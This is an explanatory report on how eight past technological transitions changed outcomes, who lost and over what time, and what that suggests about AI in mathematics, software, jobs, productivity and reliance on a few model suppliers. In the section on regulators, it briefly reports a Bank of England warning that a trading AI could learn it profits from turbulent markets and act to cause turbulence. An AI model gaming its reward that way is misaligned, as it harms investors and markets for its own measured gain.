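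However, the savings did not make up for the losses of those who lost money. An investor who sold the 100 shares in the example at half price would lose about $2,300, and would need nearly 29,000 trades to recover that amount at a saving of 8 cents each.

The record is also too short to show how bad the worst failure could be. In the 2010 crash, prices recovered before the market closed. If a similar crash had happened just before closing time, funds and lenders could have relied on false prices overnight to value holdings and demand repayment. Human dealers did not prevent the crash of October 1987, which automatic selling by large investors made worse. The Dow fell by 22.6% in a day and took nearly two years to recover. Trading programs have probably made small, sudden crashes more likely, but it is unclear whether they have also made large, lasting ones more likely.

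### Regulators on AI in trading

Most trading programs in 2010 followed rules that people had written. Trading firms now also use AI systems that learn their own strategies from data. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said a trading system could learn that it makes more money in turbulent markets and then act to cause turbulence.

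The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. It was particularly concerned about firms' reliance on a few suppliers of models and computing. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs said the Bank of England and the UK's financial regulators were too willing to wait and see. It called for stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

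## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight transitions had very different results, and most of them improved some things while making others worse.

| Case | Did outcomes improve? | Who lost? | How did results change over time? | Did the system become more fragile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning and weaving machines | Cheaper cloth, but much lower pay for many | Hand spinners and weavers | Most wage gains came after 1840 | Little evidence |
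| High-yield wheat and rice | More food, fewer infant deaths | Farmers on dry land | Gains grew for decades | Yes, where groundwater is running out |
| Newspapers and recorded music | Local news got worse, music did not | Reporters, voters, some musicians | No recovery in local news | Little evidence |
| Electronic health records | Probably, after some years | Some early patients, doctors with more paperwork | Worse at first in some hospitals | Probably |
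| Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer | No, more women died | Patients | Harm appeared years later | No sign of it |
| Software that reads breast scans | First generation no, second probably | Healthy women with false alarms | Practice did not help with the first generation | Possibly, if radiologists lose practice |
| Computers and AI tutors in schools | Gains in some trials, losses in others | Pupils who let software do the thinking | No late gain from laptops in Peru | Nobody has tested it |
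| Electronic share trading | Yes, on ordinary days | Human dealers, people who sold in the 2010 crash | Trading costs fell quickly | Yes |

### What separated the gains from the losses

Transitions tended to go better when the people choosing the new method could soon see whether it worked. A farmer could compare two fields after one harvest, and a listener could tell within minutes whether a song was good. After keyhole surgery, doctors and patients saw the shorter hospital stays, but the extra deaths came years later. In Turkey, pupils' practice scores rose sharply with ChatGPT, but a later test without AI showed that they had learned less. A product with a quick, visible benefit and a slow or hidden harm is more dangerous than one whose quality is hard to judge, because buyers think they have already checked it.

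However, buyers' judgement protects only buyers. Everyone could see that cotton cloth had become cheaper, but that did not help the weavers, who had no vote, no union and few other jobs available. English bootmakers faced a similar machine after 1850, when there was far more other work, and few lost their place in the trade. Women with cervical cancer could have had open surgery instead, but doctors had told some of them that keyhole surgery was better.

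Some losses fell on people who took no part in the purchase, such as residents of towns whose newspapers lost their classified ads, and farmers in Punjab whose neighbours sank deeper wells. Benefits to outsiders can survive if someone decides to pay for them, as foundations and governments did for high-yield seed, but nobody replaced the advertising money that had paid for political reporting.

In the United States, public money sped the spread of the first breast-scan software and of electronic health records before there was good evidence that they helped patients. The software did not help, but death rates later fell at hospitals with electronic records. Paying early spreads a technology faster whether or not it works. Waiting can also do harm, since a later start for high-yield seed would probably have meant more infant deaths.

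The same technology often helped one organisation but not another. With the same company's ordering software, deaths rose in Pittsburgh but fell at Stanford, which had spent 18 months preparing. Pupils in Sierra Leone learned from a chatbot that their teachers had built into the lesson, while most students at Maryland never opened theirs. Whole industries have taken decades to adapt, much longer than Stanford did.

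### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did little for the productivity of American factories until the 1920s. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, explained the delay in a 1990 article, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes him blaming the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam and water power.

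*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how those plants worked. One steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was running, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, whatever the order of the work, and a whole room stopped if a shaft broke.

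Most owners who bought electric motors in the 1880s and early 1890s used them to turn the same shafts. Later, many gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel or electricity made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so even the largest of these savings came to

25% × 3% = 0.75% of total cost.

Factories gained much more once they put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer crossed the building repeatedly. Removing the overhead shafts also let cranes travel anywhere and took weight off the roof. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The firms that reported their gains at engineering meetings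 were probably the successful ones, but those gains were many times larger than any possible saving on coal.

Unit drive was expensive because each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so together the motors needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the whole group. An owner whose old factory still ran had little reason to pay for that. David added that every kind of factory needed its own new layout, and it took years for enough architects and engineers to learn how to design them. Electricity from large power stations also became much cheaper only after about 1914–17.

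The output figures in the table are Devine's, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

In American manufacturing, output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. It never fell, so this was a slow start rather than a transition dip, although output per dollar of buildings and equipment fell until 1919. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) uses total factor productivity, which compares output with all the labour and capital used. This measure grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which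 suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

Electricity was only part of that cause. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had been arriving in the United States. The war interrupted this, and Congress restricted immigration in the early 1920s. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think that expensive labour pushed employers to reorganise and to keep experienced workers. If so, higher wages helped to raise productivity, which is the reverse of the productivity bandwagon.

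British factories had electrified to about the same extent as American ones by the late 1930s, but they gained less. Their total factor productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that American employers could hire many high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while in Britain apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. They also warn that a resemblance between the spread of motors and computers could be a coincidence and does not prove that a productivity surge will follow.

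### The productivity J-curve

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity, but official statistics can make the benefits of a new technology look even slower to arrive than they are. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and work out new procedures. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) calls these intangible investments and points out that national accounts mostly miss them.

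Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and 10 of them spend one year redesigning the work. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%. But if the new design is worth 10 units, the firm has produced as much as before, and the statistics leave out a tenth of it. Suppose the design then raises output to 103 units a year. Measured productivity is now 3% higher than before the redesign, although the extra 3 units are only the return on an unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips below its true level and later rises above it, in a rough J shape.

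For growth rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that official figures understate productivity growth by

(m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock),

where s is recorded investment in the technology as a share of output, and m is the total value created by each dollar of it. Suppose software spending is 2% of output, and every recorded dollar comes with $9 of unrecorded training and reorganisation, so that m is 10. If software spending grows by 8% a year and the stock of capital by 3%, the understatement is

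9 × 0.02 × (8 − 3) = 0.9 percentage points a year.

If growth in spending later slows to 1% while the stock still grows by 3%, the result is 9 × 0.02 × (1 − 3) = −0.36, so the official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.36 percentage points. Once spending and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though firms are still making unrecorded investments.

The researchers estimated m from share prices. Investors will value a company above its recorded assets if they expect its trained staff and new procedures to pay off. Each dollar of past research spending was associated with about two to three dollars of market value, and an earlier study found around $12 for each dollar of computers. These estimates may be too large, because share prices can also be high when a company has little competition or investors are too optimistic.

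In the revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. Spending on research made almost no difference, since firms have been increasing it steadily for decades. In the first draft, they also tested whether hidden investment could explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004, and found that it could not. The statistics had missed more growth in the decade before 2004 than after it, so correcting both periods made the slowdown larger.

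For AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a small but growing error. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on national productivity still appeared to be small.

The J-curve concerns errors in measuring output, so it should not be used to explain away real harm such as the deaths of children in Pittsburgh. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list Engels' pause among their historical examples, but it fits poorly because its defining feature is that wages lagged behind output, not that output was undercounted.

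Firms can suffer real losses as well. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on AI use in manufacturing, collected with the US Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An increase of one standard deviation in a factory's use of AI was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Unfinished goods also piled up and factories cut staff, and missing entries in the accounts would not cause either. A second method, designed to isolate the effect on firms that were close to the line between adopting and not adopting, put the loss at about 44%. Because this estimate is so large and applies to one group of firms, it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

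Early adopters later grew faster than other firms on average, but this comparison includes only survivors. Productivity fell most at older factories, and about half of their decline was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well before, such as lean production.

### Who lives to see the gain

Suppose a new technology leaves results 10 units a year below their old level for 10 years and 20 units a year above it from then on.

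| Period | Change from the old level, per year | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | −10 | −100 |
| Years 11–15 | +20 | 0 |
| Years 16–40 | +20 | +500 |

The gains offset the loss by the end of year 15. Workers with fewer than 15 years left before retirement never fully recover. For example, a worker with 12 years left loses 100 units and gets back 40. Someone who starts work in year 11 gains 20 units every year and loses nothing. If people value a benefit 3% less for each year they wait, break-even moves to year 17.

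The example makes the technology look better by assuming that the people who lose at first are also the ones who gain later. Hand-loom weavers' pay kept falling while other workers' wages eventually rose. Some technologies also never bring later gains. Laptops had not improved Peruvian pupils' results after ten years, and radiologists did no better with the first breast-scan software even after their first year using it.

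### How much eight cases can prove

The eight cases are not a random sample of technological change. Researchers need good records and a usable comparison, and they are drawn to surprises. Craigslist, for example, drew economists partly because it spread gradually from city to city, which let them compare cities that had it with cities that did not. Researchers rarely study tools that made a job slightly easier and harmed nobody, so the harms they do study may be unusually bad. But some harms go unstudied, as the hand spinners' losses did for generations.

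Even a random sample of eight would reveal little about how often disruption improves outcomes. If outcomes had improved in four of the eight, the true share among all transitions could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The count of eight is also arbitrary. This report counts newspapers and recorded music as one case, though their results were opposite, and counts two generations of breast-scan software as another.

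Eight cases are also too few to separate five explanations. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so at least 24 combinations have no case. With so many gaps, it is easy to find a condition that seems to explain any result. Comparisons within one industry, such as Pittsburgh with Stanford or bootmakers with weavers, are more convincing than a pattern across the whole table because fewer other things differ.

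### Did farming and industry harm the people who lived through them?

A 2026 forum post, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, considers only the two largest technological revolutions in history, farming and industry. It argues that both harmed the vast majority of the people they immediately affected, though it accepts that both were beneficial in the long run.

Farming produced more food from the same land, and populations grew. But early farmers often had worse diets, worked more, caught more infectious diseases and were shorter than hunter-gatherers. Yglesias (2026), in *Technological progress isn’t always good*, puts the period of worse health at about ten thousand years. He adds that farming societies could feed full-time soldiers, who drove hunter-gatherers off good land and killed or enslaved those who tried to stay, so people who would have preferred to keep hunting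 and gathering often had no choice.

The case against industry is weaker. The post cites the rise in deaths in the mid-1800s, especially among children in the towns, until better sanitation reduced them. Its claim that more than a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840 is far too high, since textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of workers even in 1851. Average real wages still rose a little before 1840, and might have fallen without industrialisation. A commenter on the post added that big cities had been deadly since Roman times and that child labour was already normal. Industry clearly harmed the weavers, the spinners and many people in the mill towns, but the evidence does not show that it harmed most people in Britain.

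The post widened the search by asking ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, which added writing, metalworking, and the combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When the post asked only about the immediate effects, ChatGPT listed benefits. When it then asked whether there was a plausible case that each transformation had harmed most people at first, ChatGPT gave one for all five. The post acknowledges that this was a leading question and that there have been too few such revolutions to support much confidence. An advocate of technology could have obtained an equally one-sided list by asking the opposite question.

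The post makes an exception for vaccines, sanitation and infection control, which helped people immediately and kept helping them. It suggests that technologies with a directly good purpose tend to be good from the start, while those that change production or coordination tend to strengthen people who are already powerful. The eight cases only partly fit this pattern. High-yield seed changed production and still saved many infants in poor families, and keyhole surgery for cervical cancer led to more deaths despite its directly good purpose.

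Optimists reply that the gains since 1800 far outweigh the losses. Around 1800, roughly two in five children worldwide died before five, compared with about one in 27 now. British real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900. Yglesias thinks the optimists are right about the vast majority of disputes over technology, because most of them date from the past 250 years. He argues that blocking a more productive method can protect one person's income but cannot make a whole society richer. His counterexamples are from before then. For instance, ships that could cross the Atlantic were a disaster for the Inca, whose society did not survive to share any later benefit.

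The forum post does not deny the long-run gains, so the two sides agree more than they first appear to. They differ in whose lives they count. Counting every generation since 1800 gives an enormous gain, but counting only the people alive during the change may give a loss, as with the worker in the example who has 12 years left. Project Syndicate's *Will the AI Revolution Lead to Greater Prosperity?* describes the printing press in similar terms. Cheap Bibles helped set off a series of brutal religious wars, and cheap books later spread literacy and prepared the way for the Enlightenment.

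The long-run gains are also weak evidence about any single disruption. They came from thousands of new technologies, along with public health measures, schools, unions and wider voting rights. Living standards could have risen greatly since 1800 even if a sizeable minority of those technologies had made things worse.

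## What the cases imply for judging AI

People already use AI in most of the industries that began to change after 1990, to read breast scans, draft doctors' notes, tutor pupils and summarise the news. They also use it to prove theorems, write software and answer customers' complaints. The four questions, about quality, who gains, time and fragility, apply to these uses too, though researchers can answer some of them much better than others. Quality is easiest to judge in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof.

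### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, which are questions that mathematicians have posed but not answered. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of them, about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 a result.

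For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. Anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust the company. Errors led OpenAI to withdraw three proofs and repair 14 others within four days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

In one of the October results, the model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros, the inputs at which the function equals zero, determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The result implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x to the power 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2, which reduces the error to about √x. For x = 10⁴⁰, the October result allows an error of about 10³⁵, and the Riemann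 hypothesis allows one of about 10²⁰. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis on 20 November.

djbinder, who writes on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The best earlier year had seen four. That record gives a simple counterfactual. At four a year, mathematicians would have solved about two of the problems in six months, so AI accounts for nearly all of the 32. Counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

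Whether solving a problem counts as an outcome depends on what people want from mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some to appear if mathematicians understand the new ideas well enough to apply them elsewhere. Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes a 2026 talk in which the mathematician Terence Tao argued that people also have to explain proofs clearly and understand one another's.

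Tao has also pointed to a drawback. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, he compares good open problems to a resource that people are mining "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now prompt others to solve it with AI before the original project has time to develop. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. The depletion of good problems is an externality, like the falling water table in Punjab, because whoever solves a problem gets the credit while everyone in the field loses a fruitful question.

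Mathematicians disagree about whether the trade is worth it. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Paul Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, though Aaronson points out that its members speak only for themselves.

### Papers that no computer can check

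Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Someone has to read a paper to find out whether it is any good, and AI has made papers much quicker to write than to judge. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then about two years to double again. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

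On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while the server improves its moderation. Submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). The limit is also crude because it ignores the quality of papers. At two a month, one author would need about 30 years to post the 722 papers that OpenAI published in a day.

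*Q* (2026), an August note from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, looks for a change in the pace of discovery from January 2026. New papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but METR warns against treating papers as discoveries. It cautiously concluded that discovery in mathematics had sped up "somewhat", a conclusion that is already out of date. METR also tracked seven measures of how efficient algorithms are, including the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware and the time needed to train a small language model. Progress had not clearly sped up on any of them. Companies may be keeping their best methods secret, or spending less on these problems than on others.

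### Software

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial of AI in programming. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the developers still believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

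That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR started a second trial that August with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

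METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that the second trial understates the speedup. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

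In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and tripled their speed. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates. People can also underestimate the gain. In an earlier trial with a set exercise, developers finished 56% faster with AI but estimated a gain of about 35%.

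Records of actual work give a figure between the first trial and the survey. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who work at Microsoft, studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers over the first four months of 2026. Engineers who took up AI agents, which carry out coding tasks semi-independently, merged about 24% more pull requests (batches of changes that go into the shared code) than they would have otherwise. The gain did not fade during that period. But engineers chose whether to use the tools, and the busiest were the most likely to try them, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences.

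AI can triple coding speed and still produce an overall gain of only 24%, because writing code is only part of the job. If a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI makes that three times as fast, the same work takes 32 hours, so the developer gets through 40 ÷ 32 = 1.25 times as much. If the AI also produces so much code that review takes four hours longer, the developer gets through only 40 ÷ 36 = 1.11 times as much.

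Merged code is still an output, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues say it is not the same as value. The outcome users want is software that works. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, describes data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Faros sells a remedy for such problems, and its figures have no comparison group, but they cover review, bugs and failures, which counts of merged code leave out.

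AI also finds faults in existing software. METR's August note reports that cURL, a data-transfer program used on very many devices, disclosed nine security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, of which at least 15 involved AI. This rise could be good news, since developers can fix the flaws they know about. Across all software, disclosed flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%. However, attacks often come months after a flaw is disclosed. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre added that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

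### Who gains at work

The clearest evidence that AI can help less skilled workers comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of about 5,000 customer-support agents at one company. The company gave agents an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Some agents got it earlier than others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 14–15% more problems an hour on average, and novices 34% more, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The most experienced agents gained almost no speed, and the quality of their work slipped slightly.

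The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it passed the best agents' habits on to beginners. The best agents received no extra pay for this, even though it made their know-how less scarce. Cheaper support may also mean fewer jobs. If each agent handles 15% more problems and the number of problems stays the same, a firm with 100 agents needs only about 87 (100 ÷ 1.15). English bootmakers avoided such a fall because people bought more boots when prices dropped, but customers are unlikely to want many more complaints resolved.

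If firms do need fewer people, beginners may be affected first, because it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss someone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The paper compared occupations within the same firm, so a general slump at technology companies would not explain the result. However, interest rates rose steeply at about the same time, and many firms had hired too many programmers during the pandemic. If those firms cut back by hiring fewer beginners in programming jobs, the same pattern would appear without AI.

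Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but their pay and hours did not change, and the estimates rule out an effect of more than 1%. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were common, and the survey mainly covered people who already had jobs in those occupations, so it would miss graduates who were never hired.

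The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios's account of a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from hires that firms never made rather than from layoffs, and the report points to AI as a possible cause.

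The other 800,000 jobs count as missing only if white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020. The decline also started when few firms had put AI to serious use. If AI were the main cause, the industries most exposed to it should have lost the most jobs. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found no such pattern in official American data up to the first quarter of 2026. Because they compared industries, they could have missed job losses among young workers that were offset by gains among older workers. Both researchers work at micro1, which supplies AI developers with human-made training data, so they have some interest in a reassuring answer.

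Esposito and Zhang also think job statistics make a new technology look worse at first, because they record lost jobs promptly and new firms late. As computers spread between 1982 and 1998, American firms in their first year added about 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about one million on balance. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 employed 42% of workers. In their model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. Studies they cite find that business start-ups have risen by 10–20% in the industries where AI makes founding a company easier. This is a hopeful sign, but more start-ups do not yet mean more jobs, and jobs they create later may not go to the people who cannot find work now, such as young programmers.

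### Productivity in 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, but above the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the stock-market boom that came with it. The effect of construction is small because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that buys chips from abroad, American production rises by only $30 million. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

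Spending on data centres raises GDP whether or not the AI they run proves useful, just as Medicare's payments for the first breast-scan software counted as medical output. Productivity figures are more informative, but even a real gain would be hard to see in them. If AI saved 15% of the time on a tenth of all work, output per hour would rise by about 1.5%. Spread over five years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, and annual productivity growth often moves by a full point for other reasons. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, so an absence of clear gains in 2026 is poor evidence about AI's effect by 2036. It does count against claims that AI has already transformed the economy.

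### Dependence on a few models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). For 19 days, every business that relied on them had to use a weaker Anthropic model or switch to another company's.

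The software had not failed. Staged releases, which would probably have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, offer no protection against a government order. Businesses can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier's model ready and regularly testing that their work runs on it. This works better for one firm switching alone than for many switching at once. Suppose three suppliers can each handle 100 units of work and each receive 80. If one withdraws, the other two can handle only 200 of the 240 units, so a sixth of the work goes undone. Like share dealers in 2010, AI companies have little reason to pay for spare capacity that they need only in a crisis.

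Switching suppliers also gives less protection against mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared many language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. A bank that uses one model to check another's work may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

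People's ability to work without AI is part of the backup too. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That may be only a preference, but skills can also fade or never develop. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on later tests of what they had learned. Developers who asked the AI about concepts or adapted its suggestions by hand kept their understanding, while those who handed the work over to it did not.

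Aouad and colleagues built a mathematical model of what could follow. People work less hard when a tool helps them, and skill grows with effort, so better tools can leave a workforce less skilled. An invented example shows how output could then fall even though the tool helps everyone who uses it. Suppose half of a firm's workers are experts who complete 12 tasks a day and half are novices who complete eight, an average of ten. AI adds one task a day for each of them. But if people learn less on the job, and after some years only a fifth are experts, the average is

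(0.2 × 13) + (0.8 × 9) = 9.8 tasks a day.

In the first year, when the share of experts had barely changed, the firm would have measured an average output of 11 and judged the tool a success. If the AI then became unavailable, output would drop to 8.8. The model shows only that this could happen. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss of skill after they stopped using AI.

### Why a benchmark score is not an outcome

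AI companies mostly report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In SWE-bench, for example, a model gets a software project and a description of a fault in it, and has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. A high score is evidence that a model can do this kind of task, but it may not lead to better outcomes, for several reasons.

The score can mislead. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. The benchmark also leaves out finding the fault and describing it clearly, which can be the hardest part of real work.

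People and organisations also use tools differently in everyday work than in tests. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* reports that developers finished a standard exercise 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, and that field experiments at companies found 26% more output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite other field experiments that found no significant change. Similar gaps between tests and everyday use appeared with the first breast-scan software, which did well on selected scans, and at the University of Maryland, where most students never opened the chatbot.

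Mathematics is unusual because the benchmark and the work are nearly the same. Someone writes down the problem in advance, and a checker can confirm the answer. For most other work, researchers need to study what happens when people use the AI.

Such a study needs a randomly chosen comparison group. METR's experience shows that individual developers may refuse to go without AI, so it may be better for a company to give teams a new tool at different times, in random order. It helps if teams rarely work on each other's code, because a team without AI is no longer a clean comparison if it has to review many AI-written changes.

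The study should also count something that users care about, such as faults that reach customers. Suppose teams average 10 serious faults a year each, with a standard deviation of 5. With 200 teams in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(5²/200 + 5²/200) = 0.5 faults a year,

and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a change about 2.8 times as large as its standard error. Here that is 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 faults, or 14% of the average. With 2,000 teams in each group, the size of the Faros data, the study could detect a change of about 4%. Faults appear slowly, so researchers should keep counting for at least a year after the code goes into use. They should also test how people perform with the AI switched off, as the Turkish school experiment did, and record what happened to the people whom the company did not hire.

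Companies replace their models every few months, so a model may be gone before a trial of it ends. Swedish researchers began enrolling women in the breast-screening trial in 2021 and published the interval-cancer results in 2026. Companies can partly solve this problem by introducing each new model in stages, with randomised start dates, and running a new comparison every time. If they publish the results, outsiders can see whether the effect is growing.

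### Is history a guide?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They expect its economic effects to take decades because a new technology has to pass through several stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, safety rules and caution slow adoption further.

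They also distinguish between trying a tool and depending on it. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but a survey they cite put its use at only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity rose by 0.1–0.9%. The history of electric factories supports their view, as do Microsoft's 24% gain and the modest national figures. Their view would also explain why mathematics changed first, since a proof doesn't need a clinical trial, a regulator or customers willing to change their habits.

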